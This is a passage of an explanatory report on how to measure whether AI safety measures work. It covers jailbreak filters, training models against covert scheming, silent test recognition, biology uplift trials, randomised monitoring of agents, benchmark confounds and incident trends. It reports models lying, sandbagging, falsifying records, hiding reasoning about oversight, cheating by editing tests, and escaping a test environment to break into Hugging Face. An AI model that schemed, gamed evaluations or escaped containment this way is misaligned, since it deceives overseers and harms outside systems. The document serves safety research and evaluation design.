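| Previous generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Filter reads question and answer together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, stronger one if needed | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
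| Final version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The rate fell by almost three-quarters from the first system to the last, but the systems were not compared in a single experiment. They protected different models, and the team changed the questions and the prize rules along the way. Cunningham and colleagues think the choice of model matters little, because earlier work suggests that a system's resistance to attack depends mostly on the filter.

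The counts are also small. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, so even if the final version were no better, attackers would find one or none about 12% of the time. Expert attackers outside the prize scheme also found jailbreaks for the two-stage system that worked across its target questions, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

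How much the refusal rate improved depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, a fall of 87%. Compared with their own rebuilt version of the older system, which refused 0.073% of traffic, the fall is just under a third.

A filter can also reduce harm even when an attack gets past it. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly in normal use, but only 49% and 32.3% when the team wrapped the questions in two attacks of the new type. Someone who used those attacks would get past the filter but receive worse help, which a count of successful and failed jailbreaks would miss.

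### Training a model not to act covertly

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried to train models not to take covert actions, such as lying to a supervisor or hiding a broken rule. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the study's design. The researchers started with o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models that reason in writing before they act. They gave each model a short set of principles against deception and had it work through exercises. They kept the runs in which the model cited the principles and behaved honestly, then trained it to reproduce those runs without seeing the principles. In a further round of training, they rewarded honest actions and ignored the reasoning.

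In most exercises the model could finish its task only by secretly breaking a rule, so the right response was to decline. The researchers included similar exercises with an honest solution so that a model couldn't score perfectly by refusing everything.

They then compared the trained and untrained versions in 26 test settings that differed from the exercises and covered sabotage, deliberate underperformance and false reporting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of runs for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Staff spent days reading the models' reasoning and counted only unmistakable cases. A looser count would roughly double every figure.

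The training also changed how often the models noticed they were being tested. The share of runs in which o3 wrote that someone was testing its honesty or alignment roughly doubled, to about 5%. A model that has learned "be honest when this looks like an honesty test" would score as well as one that has learned to be honest, but would go back to deceiving people after release. Both copies took the same tests at the same time, so a moving baseline did not distort the result, but the training may have changed how the model responds to being tested.

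After training, o3 mentioned a test in about 5% of runs. Even if it would otherwise have acted covertly in every one of them, this written recognition would explain at most about 5 points of its 12.6-percentage-point improvement. The other 7.6 points would need another explanation.

But models can recognise a test without writing it down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on two Anthropic models. When AISI asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11% for Opus 4.5. If o3 silently recognised tests in another 8% of runs, recognition could in principle explain its whole improvement.

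Researchers do not yet have a reliable way to detect silent recognition. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model, Qwen3.5-27B, to stop discussing tests in its reasoning and to add the symbol "§" to its answer whenever it recognised one, so they could identify the runs that involved recognition. They then tried three families of methods for reading a model's internal activity, without supplying the symbol's meaning. None consistently beat chance, even though the model was picking up on conspicuous cues.

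Researchers also disagree about how much it matters that a model recognizes a test. According to OpenAI, o3's remarks about being in a test affected how often it misbehaved. Donnelly and colleagues also cite work on openly available reasoning models in which adding or deleting such remarks had small effects at most.

OpenAI described a similar puzzle in March 2026. In a test that tempted o3 to falsify records, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% of runs late in its capabilities training to 0.7% in the released version. Reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% over the same period. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell which explanation was correct.

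*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model so often mentioned being in a test. More realistic tests would help only up to a point. As the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes, many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

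### Trials with human participants

A filter that stops dangerous answers prevents little harm if those answers would not have helped anyone. Randomised uplift trials measure how much such answers help.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a physical biology laboratory. It ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, with 153 participants who had minimal laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

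Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, a gap just short of statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures and were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When the team pooled all the tasks in an analysis it had not planned, AI appeared to make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

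These results do not rule out a substantial effect. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either arm finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Results differ on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a test of practical virology knowledge, their average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. Both sets of results can be right, because answering a question about a procedure is different from carrying it out. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) argues that a valid result often doesn't support the broader claim people draw from it. For example, a model that can spot errors planted in a published protocol may not be able to help someone work out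 why their own experiment failed.

Uplift sets a limit on what a refusal can achieve. Consider a person who keeps trying after a chatbot turns them away. Let p(model) be their chance of success with the model's full help, and p(alternatives) their chance with whatever else they can still use. Then

successes averted per attempt ≤ p(model) − p(alternatives)

A refusal reaches this limit only if people can't get around it. For the core tasks in the Active Site trial, the best estimate of the difference is slightly below zero. If that is right, a refusal would avert no successes. But the confidence interval is wide. At its upper end, people with AI would succeed 2.62 times as often as people without it, or about 17% of the time compared with 6.6%. A perfect refusal could then avert up to 11 successes per 100 attempts.

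Those figures apply only if every AI model refuses, because participants in the control arm had no AI model. In the earlier example of novices planning a laboratory procedure, the new model added 2 percentage points over a competitor's model and 40 over the tools of 2023. Its refusals could therefore prevent at most 2 successes per 100 attempts while the competitor's model remained available, and at most 40 if no AI model would help.

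Refusals could also prevent harm by discouraging people, an effect these trials cannot measure. Some people would give up after a refusal, and others would never start without a helpful chatbot. Researchers recruit and pay their participants, so both arms contain people who have already agreed to try.

### Randomised checks within an agent's run

An AI agent may take dozens of actions in a single task, and checking all of them is slow and expensive. *Knowing When to Intervene* presents a framework for estimating which checks are worth making. Each time an agent proposes an action, such as cancelling a customer's order, software tosses a coin. If it lands heads, a stronger model reviews the action and can replace it. Otherwise the agent goes ahead, and its unreviewed decisions serve as controls for the reviewed ones in the same run.

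To estimate the effect of a check, the researchers calculate a score for each decision:

score = (m₁ − m₀) + (A ÷ e) × (Y − m₁) − ((1 − A) ÷ (1 − e)) × (Y − m₀)

Here Y is the final outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. A is 1 if the reviewer checked the action and 0 if not, and e is the chance of a check, which was one half. A statistical model fitted to other runs predicts the outcome with a check (m₁) and without one (m₀). The estimated effect is the average score over many decisions. Statisticians call this method augmented inverse probability weighting.

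Suppose the agent succeeds 80% of the time after a check and 60% of the time without one, but the statistical model wrongly predicts 50% for both. Checked decisions then have an average score of 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6, and unchecked ones −2 × (0.6 − 0.5) = −0.2. Half the decisions fall in each group, so the overall average is 0.2, which matches the true effect of 20 percentage points. Bad predictions don't bias the estimate, because the researchers set the chance of a check themselves, but better predictions make it more precise.

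The researchers first tried this on simulated customer service, with 2,280 runs per agent. For an agent running on GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, checks raised the success rate both when the agent looked up information and when it changed a record. For Claude Haiku 5.5, checks on look-ups made almost no difference on average. But checks on one type of look-up, retrieving account details, did help, and a company that looked only at the average would have dropped them.

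In a simulated phone, checks on a tool that converts dates into timestamps raised the agent's score by 6.9 points (confidence interval 1.2 to 12.6). The study reported results for 49 groups of actions in that setting. Even if checks had no effect, two or three groups would appear to show one by luck, so a company should confirm a promising result in a new trial before acting on it.

The same method can show when an agent is most vulnerable. In a coding experiment, the researchers randomly gave an agent either neutral notes or notes urging it to cheat by editing the tests. The hostile notes raised the rate of rule-breaking by 3.3 percentage points after the first failed attempt, and by 9.4 points when the agent had one attempt left. A company with a limited budget for monitoring might therefore watch agents most closely when they are about to run out of attempts.

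The effect of one check also depends on which checks follow it. The paper separately estimates a check's effect when later checks remain random, its effect when no more checks follow, and the gain from a rule such as "review every cancellation". Only the first estimate avoids extra modelling assumptions. The researchers tested those assumptions by running nine such rules in the customer service simulation, 456 times each. The model-based estimates and the direct runs both showed a gain from every rule, and their confidence intervals overlapped each time.

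These results all come from fairly small models in simulations, and two of the three settings measured how well the agent did its job rather than whether it caused harm. But a company could run the same experiment continuously on agents in real use, which would give it a new control group every week as its models and customers changed. It would have to let some actions through without review, which is tolerable only where mistakes are easy to undo. It could leave just 10% unreviewed, but each unreviewed action would then have a weight of 10 instead of 2, so the estimate would need more data to be equally precise.

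### When the control arm ages

An experiment measures an effect against the alternatives that existed when it ran. To create a control arm without AI, Hong and colleagues had to block both chatbots and the AI-written answers that search engines now show above their results. But someone who turns to an ordinary web search after a chatbot refuses will still see those answers. The control participants therefore had less help than that person would have, so the trial's estimate of uplift probably overstates what one company's refusal can avert.

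People may also refuse to be in the control arm. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in early 2025 in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools. It began a second trial that August with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, again randomly choosing which tasks allowed AI. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for programmers returning from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero.

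In February 2026, METR (2026) announced that it no longer trusted the design. More programmers were declining to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

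Suppose AI saves 50% of the time on half of a programmer's tasks and 5% on the other half, and all the tasks would take equally long without it. The true saving is 27.5%. If the programmer submits only tasks from the second half, the trial will measure a saving of 5%, even if it assigns them at random. METR therefore thinks its figures are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. It is considering shorter trials with higher pay, fixed tasks that participants cannot choose, and assigning each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI, though the last option might deter even more of the keenest AI users.

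Trials of dangerous skills could have the same bias. If the people who get the most from AI are unwilling to go eight weeks without it, a trial will underestimate uplift, and therefore how much harm a refusal could prevent. Blocking AI search answers biases the estimate in the opposite direction, and nobody has measured which error is larger.

### New models and new attacks

The treatment changes too. Participants in the Active Site trial gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The "AI" arm therefore used a mixture of models, none newer than August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could enable. Participants failed partly because the models often gave them incorrect genetic sequences, which later models may get right.

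Safeguards can also work differently on later models. During training meant to improve o3's general abilities, before any safety training, the share of runs in which it said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. For Anthropic's later Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 54% by the strictest measure in the FAR.AI talk. If researchers repeated the covert-action study on a model like that and saw a drop from 13% to 0.4%, the model's openly stated recognition of the tests could account for the whole drop. The same result would then be much weaker evidence for o3's successors than it was for o3, where it was fairly convincing.

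A fixed set of test attacks doesn't capture how attackers respond to a safeguard once it is in use. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of the jailbreaks known at release. Attackers then invent a method that the filter blocks only 20% of the time, and they come to use it in half of all attempts. The filter now blocks 57.5% of attacks, although rerunning the original test would still give 95%. Anthropic has found new ways around its own filters, which shows why a lab has to keep collecting new attacks.

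### Choosing what to compare with

A sound, current experiment can still compare the wrong things. Tappin discusses a study in *Science* in which participants discussed a real personal conflict with either a flattering chatbot or a non-flattering one. Those who got the flattering chatbot were more convinced that they were in the right and less inclined to apologise. The study concluded that flattery by AI is harmful.

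Tappin objects that most people would not otherwise take their quarrels to a non-flattering chatbot. They might talk to a spouse or a friend, who could be just as quick to take their side. The study did find that chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but the humans were mostly strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. The experiment therefore cannot show whether flattering chatbots leave people worse off than they would be without chatbots.

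To credit a safeguard, an experiment should compare two versions of a chatbot. A developer that trains its model to flatter less replaces one chatbot with another, and its users do not go back to asking their friends. But in one experiment, the researchers told the non-flattering chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Developers are unlikely to release a model like that, so the experiment probably overstates what a realistic fix would achieve. A fairer test would use the model the developer plans to ship.

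A badly chosen control condition can even harm participants. Tappin describes a four-week trial in which Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. The control group was on a waiting list, and being told to wait for treatment may itself make people feel worse, which could account for part of Therabot's apparent benefit.

### Designing the next experiment

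Anthropic's comparison of its four filters would have been much more convincing if the team had randomly assigned attackers to the filters, tested them all in the same weeks, and used the same questions and underlying model for each. A lab that upgrades its model and its filter together should at least test the old filter on the new model. Otherwise it cannot tell which change caused any difference in the results.

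An uplift trial can measure a safeguard's effect directly if it has three arms. One group can use any currently available tool, including AI search answers and competitors' chatbots, except the company's model. A second group also gets the company's model with its safeguard, and a third gets the model without it. Participants in the second and third groups must remain free to use the other tools, as a real person would be after a refusal.

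| Difference in success rates | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Model without safeguard, minus other tools only | The most that a refusal can avert |
| Model without safeguard, minus model with safeguard | What the safeguard does avert |
| Model with safeguard, minus other tools only | The risk that the protected model still adds |

A trial comparing people with and without a safeguard would be expensive because it would need many participants. If 6.6% of people succeed in one arm, as in the Active Site control group, the trial needs about 320 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a success rate twice as high in the other. That is more than four times as many as Active Site had. Measuring how far people get through a procedure requires fewer participants than counting how many finish, but it is a less direct measure of danger.

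Tests that switch a filter on and off are cheap enough to repeat for every new model, using attacks collected since the previous model. Labs could run human trials less often, but run one sooner if the filter tests show a jump in what models can do. Anyone publishing an effect should state the model, the alternatives people had and the date, so that readers can tell when the figure is out of date. An example is "three fewer successes per 100 attempts by novices, compared with the same model unfiltered, when they could also use any public tool available in November 2026".

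## Before-and-after comparisons of models and incidents

Most claims that AI has become safer involve no control group. A developer reports that its new model did better on a safety test than the previous one, or an agency reports that incidents fell after a rule took effect, and readers credit the intervention. But the difference also includes any change that would have happened anyway. For test scores, much of that change can come from models becoming generally more capable.

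### Subtracting what capability predicts

A more capable model may score better on a safety test simply because it understands the questions better. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how susceptible common safety tests were to this problem. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled the scores so that every test had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted mix of tests on which the models differed most. That mix accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used each model's result on it as its capabilities score. Llama-3 8B scored 1.10, and the much larger Llama-3 70B scored 4.58. Finally, they ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation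 between the capabilities ranking and each safety ranking. Identical rankings give a correlation of 100%, and unrelated ones about 0.

Two of the tests were common measures of alignment, or how well a model does what people want. MT-Bench, in which an AI judge marks answers to 80 questions, correlated with capability at 78.7%, and Chatbot Arena, in which the public votes between two anonymous models, at 62.1%. The capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so the two alignment tests tracked capability about as closely as the capability tests tracked one another. Their correlations with the computing used in training were almost the same, at 79.8% and 61.5%. A developer could therefore expect a better alignment score just from training a bigger model.

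These figures are for 2024 models. Both tests reward good answers of any kind, which makes them easy to criticize. But Ren and colleagues also found high correlations for many other safety tests, and found it hard to predict which ones would show them.

A correlation shows that a test is open to misreading, but not how much of a particular gain to discount. For that, an analyst can fit a line through the scores of many models:

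predicted safety score = intercept + slope × capabilities score

The part of a new model's gain that capability does not predict is then

unexplained gain = change in safety score − slope × change in capabilities score

Suppose models typically gain 4 points on some safety test for each unit of capability. Moving from Llama-3 8B to Llama-3 70B adds 3.48 units, so the expected gain is 13.9 points. If the score rose by 16 points, only 2.1 of them could be credited to the developer's safety work.

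Subtracting the change predicted from capability can also increase a safeguard's credit. More capable models might score worse on a test of whether a model helps attackers, losing 4 points per unit of capability. A developer that kept its score level while capability rose by 3.48 units would have offset a predicted loss of 13.9 points, but a before-and-after comparison would show no change.

The line can mislead if the companies with the most capable models also work hardest on safety. Its slope then reflects both, so subtracting the predicted gain takes away credit that the safety work deserves. Fitting the line only to models that lack the technique in question would help. Individual models also scatter around the line, and if they typically fall 5 points from it, an unexplained gain of 2.1 points may be chance. A new leading model is usually more capable than the older ones used to fit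 the line, so its predicted score is an extrapolation. An up-to-date capabilities score would also need harder tests, because the best models now answer nearly every question correctly on several of the original twelve.

### More than one kind of safety

The subtraction treats safety as a single quantity, and the UK's AISI has published evidence against that. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, put questions from eight safety benchmarks to 192 models. They analysed the answers with a method from educational testing that estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is at the same time. The chance that a model gives the answer the benchmark rewards is

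P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates models just above that level from models just below it. "Ability" here only means a tendency to give the rewarded answer, which is often a refusal.

The eight benchmarks do not all seem to measure the same thing, since a single factor explained only 47% of the differences between the 134 models with complete scores. Three factors explained 77%. The researchers called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, though they could not firmly rule out a two-factor solution. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01.

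Some benchmarks reward opposite behavior. Models that did well on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, usually did well on the similar SORRY-Bench (a correlation of 0.89) but tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. The suite has more benchmarks that reward refusal, so refusing more of everything raises a model's average. If a stricter model gains 10 points on each of three refusal benchmarks and loses 10 on OR-Bench-Hard, its average across the suite's eight benchmarks rises by 2.5 points, even though it may be no better at telling a dangerous request from a harmless one.

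The three factors come from the safety benchmarks alone, so a developer would still have to subtract the effect of capability from each one.

Scores can also jump without any change to the model. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, the median rise in ability was 1.69. On a question with a discrimination parameter (a) of 1, that rise would take a model from answering safely half the time to 84% of the time. A new model that is better at recognising tests could show a similar jump without being told. Comparing a model's ability with its own earlier score caught 84% of the runs in which the instruction applied to every question, but this check would also flag a real improvement.

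The method also makes frequent testing cheaper. On several benchmarks, it estimated the full score from about ten questions, each chosen based on the model's previous answers, at 1–3% of the cost of running the whole benchmark. A developer could test every week instead of once per release and see whether scores were already rising before it added a safeguard.

### A claim about self-harm conversations

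Mengesha and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's undesired responses about self-harm fell from about 60% to 8% during 2025, based on figures from an OpenAI update on its prevention work.

These figures are good evidence that the later models behaved better in OpenAI's test conversations, but weaker evidence that the prevention work was effective. Of the 52-percentage-point drop in undesired responses, 40 points came in August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, so that step would include the effect of any gain in general ability. The other 12 points came from an October update to GPT-5, which probably changed general ability less. The October step is therefore better evidence for targeted safety training. It cut undesired responses by 60%, nearly as large a proportion as the two-thirds cut in August.

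OpenAI could separate the two explanations by testing models of varying ability without such training on the same conversations, then subtracting the change that capability predicts. It could also apply the October training to GPT-4o and compare the result with the original.

Even a clear answer would apply only to the test. Mengesha and colleagues note that OpenAI reported some results only as graphs or relative changes, that earlier models deteriorated more in long conversations, and that some users choose a model other than the default.

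### Separating harm from exposure

The number of incidents depends on both how much people use a model and how dangerous it is, and a test score doesn't account for use. Mengesha and colleagues designed a framework for separating use from danger. It starts with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. For self-harm, they considered conversations in which US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked in how many of these per year a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, such thoughts or behavior.

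The analyst then estimates exposure and harm for two periods and classifies the trend:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the estimates are too uncertain to distinguish a trend, the case is unclassifiable.

News reports would have been a poor source for the self-harm question. The AI Incident Database, which collects such reports, had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The estimated number of harms in them rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one of which covered OpenAI's statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. In a before-and-after comparison of the database, that disclosure would have appeared as a sharp rise in harm.

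Mengesha and colleagues based their estimate on usage figures instead. About 18% of ChatGPT's users were in the United States, and about 75% of visits to the main chatbots went to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, which gives 140 million × 0.18 ÷ 0.75, or about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots. By December 2025 the estimate was 243 million. They applied OpenAI's rates month by month to get the yearly totals given earlier, in which conversations tripled and bad responses grew by a factor of about 1.7.

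Harm per conversation therefore fell to about 55% of its earlier level, which counts as "mitigating" under the framework. Of the weight not given to that label, 31.6 percentage points went to "unclassifiable" and 9.8 to "escalating".

The falling rate is not independent evidence that chatbots improved. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm from OpenAI's share of undesired responses, so dividing harm by conversations gives that same share, averaged over the year. This repeats the claim about model scores and extends it to every chatbot in the country. If ChatGPT accounted for two-thirds of the conversations in 2025 and its competitors' rate had stayed at 60%, the overall rate would have been 42% instead of 33%, with about 5 million undesired responses.

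### Why a falling rate does not identify the cause

Mengesha and colleagues write that a "mitigating" trend suggests existing safeguards are working. The trend is consistent with that, but separating exposure from harm rules out only one rival explanation, growth in use. The rate of harm might also have fallen without the safeguards.

A change in who uses a product can by itself lower the rate of bad responses. Suppose a chatbot responds badly in 50% of long conversations about self-harm and 10% of short ones. If half the conversations are long, the overall rate is 30%. If new users then join who mostly have short conversations, and the share of long conversations falls to a quarter, the overall rate drops to 20%. The chatbot has not improved, and long conversations are as dangerous as before. Breaking the rate down by conversation length and user age would reveal this, but Mengesha and colleagues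 had to treat all conversations as equivalent.

Long periods also hide the order of events. GPT-5 and its October update were both released in 2025, so an annual comparison cannot separate their effects from each other or from those of any other change that year. The framework would also miss a sharp rise that reversed before the year ended.

### Seventeen events in autonomous driving

Shorter windows around a known date should make it easier to tie a change to its cause. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried this with 75 autonomous vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering July 2014 to February 2025. They chose 17 events that might have affected how often incidents occurred: three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three new deployments. For each event, they compared the average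 number of incidents in the six months before and after.

After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no event had a significant effect. They had expected eight of the 17 events to reduce incidents and nine to increase them, but incidents changed in the expected direction after only six.

The study could have missed large effects, so its result does not show that the regulations failed. The database averages about 0.6 incidents a month, and 57% of months have none, so a six-month window contains three or four on average. Suppose a rule halved the expected number from 3.5 to 1.75. If incidents occur independently, the later window would still contain at least as many as the earlier one about 29% of the time.

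Several windows also overlap. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and the company suspended testing within nine days. In monthly data, the death and the suspension share the same before and after periods. Both therefore get the same estimate, a fall of 0.68 standard deviations, even though the death was supposed to raise risk and the suspension to lower it.

In another case, the sign of the effect depended on the data source. The robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Incidents in the database rose by 0.37 standard deviations because the press covered the story heavily. California requires companies to report every collision involving a test vehicle, and in those records Cruise's collisions fell from six to eight a month to almost none. Collisions did fall, but mostly because Cruise's cars were no longer on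 the road, so the drop doesn't show whether its driving became safer per mile.

Abraham and colleagues did find a significant effect in a similar analysis of deepfakes, realistic fake images, audio or video. Their measure of risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations around the time of a TikTok policy of August 2020, and they count this as a success for platform rules. The evidence for this is thin. Their analysis dates the start of the low period to July, a month before the policy. Incidents averaged 0.3 a month during that period, slightly more than the 0.2 a month before it. Risk fell only relative to a prediction based on the popularity of deepfake software and on web searches, so the policy deserves credit only if that prediction was right.

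### Using the earlier trend

A comparison of two averages ignores whether risk was already rising or falling. An interrupted time series uses the earlier trend as the counterfactual. The analyst needs regular measurements from well before and after an intervention, and fits this equation:

harm in month t = level + slope × t + step × after + bend × months since the start

"After" is 0 before the intervention and 1 from its first month. The level and slope describe the earlier trend. The step is any sudden change when the intervention begins, and the bend is any change in the trend afterwards.

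Suppose there are 100 harmful events in month 1, and the monthly count rises by 5 each month to reach 155 in month 12. A filter starts in month 13. On the earlier trend there would be 160 events that month, but only 130 occur. The count then keeps rising by 5 a month.

| | Average, months 1–12 | Average, months 13–24 | Apparent effect per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before-after comparison | 127.5 | 157.5 | +30 |
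| Interrupted time series | Not needed | 157.5 observed, 187.5 predicted | −30 |

The before-after comparison suggests that the filter added 30 events a month, and the time series suggests that it prevented 30. The time-series estimate is right if the trend would have continued without the filter. That is hard to assume in AI, because a single model release can change the trend, and the prediction becomes less reliable each month after the intervention. A sudden change in level in the first month is usually more convincing than a change in slope that appears half a year later.

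Incidents must also be counted the same way before and after. Operators of self-driving cars in the US report crashes under a federal order. Waymo (2025), which runs a driverless taxi service, warned users of its crash data that an amended version of the order took effect after 16 June 2025. Anyone using those reports to evaluate a safety measure introduced that summer would have to check whether a change in the number of reported crashes came from the measure or from the amendment.

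Most AI incident series are too sparse for this method, and the 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents would support only a very rough trend. Model tests are more promising because a developer could use a ten-question version of a benchmark to collect weekly scores for a year before introducing a safeguard.

### After an alarming month

Companies and governments often act just after something has gone badly wrong, which makes their actions look effective. A very bad month is usually partly bad luck, so the next is likely to be closer to average whatever anyone does. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

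The autonomous-vehicle data show how strong the effect can be. Abraham and colleagues fitted a forecasting model to the series and found that a sudden rise faded almost completely within one month. February 2025 had four incidents, as many as any month on record, and the model predicted 0.8 for March. If a rule had been introduced at the end of February, incidents would have been expected to fall by 80% even if nobody complied with it.

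Incidents rose after a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot in May 2016 and fell after the US road-safety regulator published its first policy on automated vehicles that September. The months before the policy included the rise after the crash, so some decline was likely even without the policy.

Some rises last, and regression to the mean does not apply to them. By the same researchers' measure, deepfake risk rose in March 2022 and was still high 43 months later. An analyst therefore needs enough history to judge whether a rise is a temporary spike or a new level. If the history is too short, excluding the month that prompted the intervention from the "before" period helps.

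### When everyone reacts at once

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from their test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. Many things changed in the same few weeks, which will make it hard to tell later which safety measure reduced such incidents. The table draws on OpenAI's statement about the incident, its later *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and a report by The Next Web.

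| When | Change | Likely influence on recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI paused research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Fewer opportunities |
| July | OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its models to improve its defences | Fewer successful attacks |
| July | Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained access to real organisations during tests | More reports |
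| 7 August | OpenAI extended monitoring to all use of tools by its new model, Astra | More detection, and earlier intervention |
| By 18 August | OpenAI paused a type of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold | Fewer opportunities |
| By 18 August | OpenAI isolated risky workloads and used its alignment techniques at more stages of training | Fewer attempts and fewer escapes |

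Legislators reacted too. CPO Magazine reported several new bills, including an AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives.

If OpenAI recorded fewer escapes that autumn, the cause could be stronger isolation, better-behaved models or the smaller number of runs. Fewer runs would reduce exposure only until training returned to its normal pace. A rise would be just as ambiguous, because the new monitoring could find incidents that would previously have gone unnoticed. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that, according to an OpenAI employee, the system used for evaluations had not been monitored by default.

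The "before" figure is also unreliable. The same employee told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. OpenAI did not have to report this one under California or New York law, which requires reports only when an incident risks causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A "before" count based on public disclosures would therefore be close to zero, however many escapes there had been.

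The incident may not have caused all of the changes that followed it. OpenAI also cited early evidence that Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company describing the new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". If Astra's abilities would have prompted the same measures in August anyway, the incident brought them forward by a few weeks at most.

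An interrupted time series cannot separate the effects of changes that start together, however much data there is. Comparing workloads that changed at different times may be more useful. OpenAI checked its research workloads one by one before letting them resume, and some moved to the new controls earlier than others. A log of when each workload moved, with its number of runs and alerts, would be better evidence about the controls than company-wide totals from before and after July.

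Outsiders seldom know when an intervention began. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 179 findings by outside evaluators that indicated a significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly attributed to the finding. The companies may have responded privately, but outsiders cannot tell when those responses began.

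### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo avoids some of these problems by comparing its cars with human drivers in the same cities instead of with its own past record. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% lower, or 841 fewer such crashes over that distance. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

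Waymo's crash rate has to be compared with that of human drivers in the same places. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Comparing Waymo's San Francisco cars with Phoenix drivers would show a reduction of 66%, but the reduction against San Francisco drivers is 90%. Some streets within a city are also more dangerous than others, so Waymo weights the human benchmark toward the areas where its cars drive most. The benchmark therefore rises as the service spreads to more dangerous streets.

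Waymo also corrects for unreported crashes. US government researchers estimate that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human crash rate accordingly. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The correction is a national average and may not fit each city, but the conclusion holds without it.

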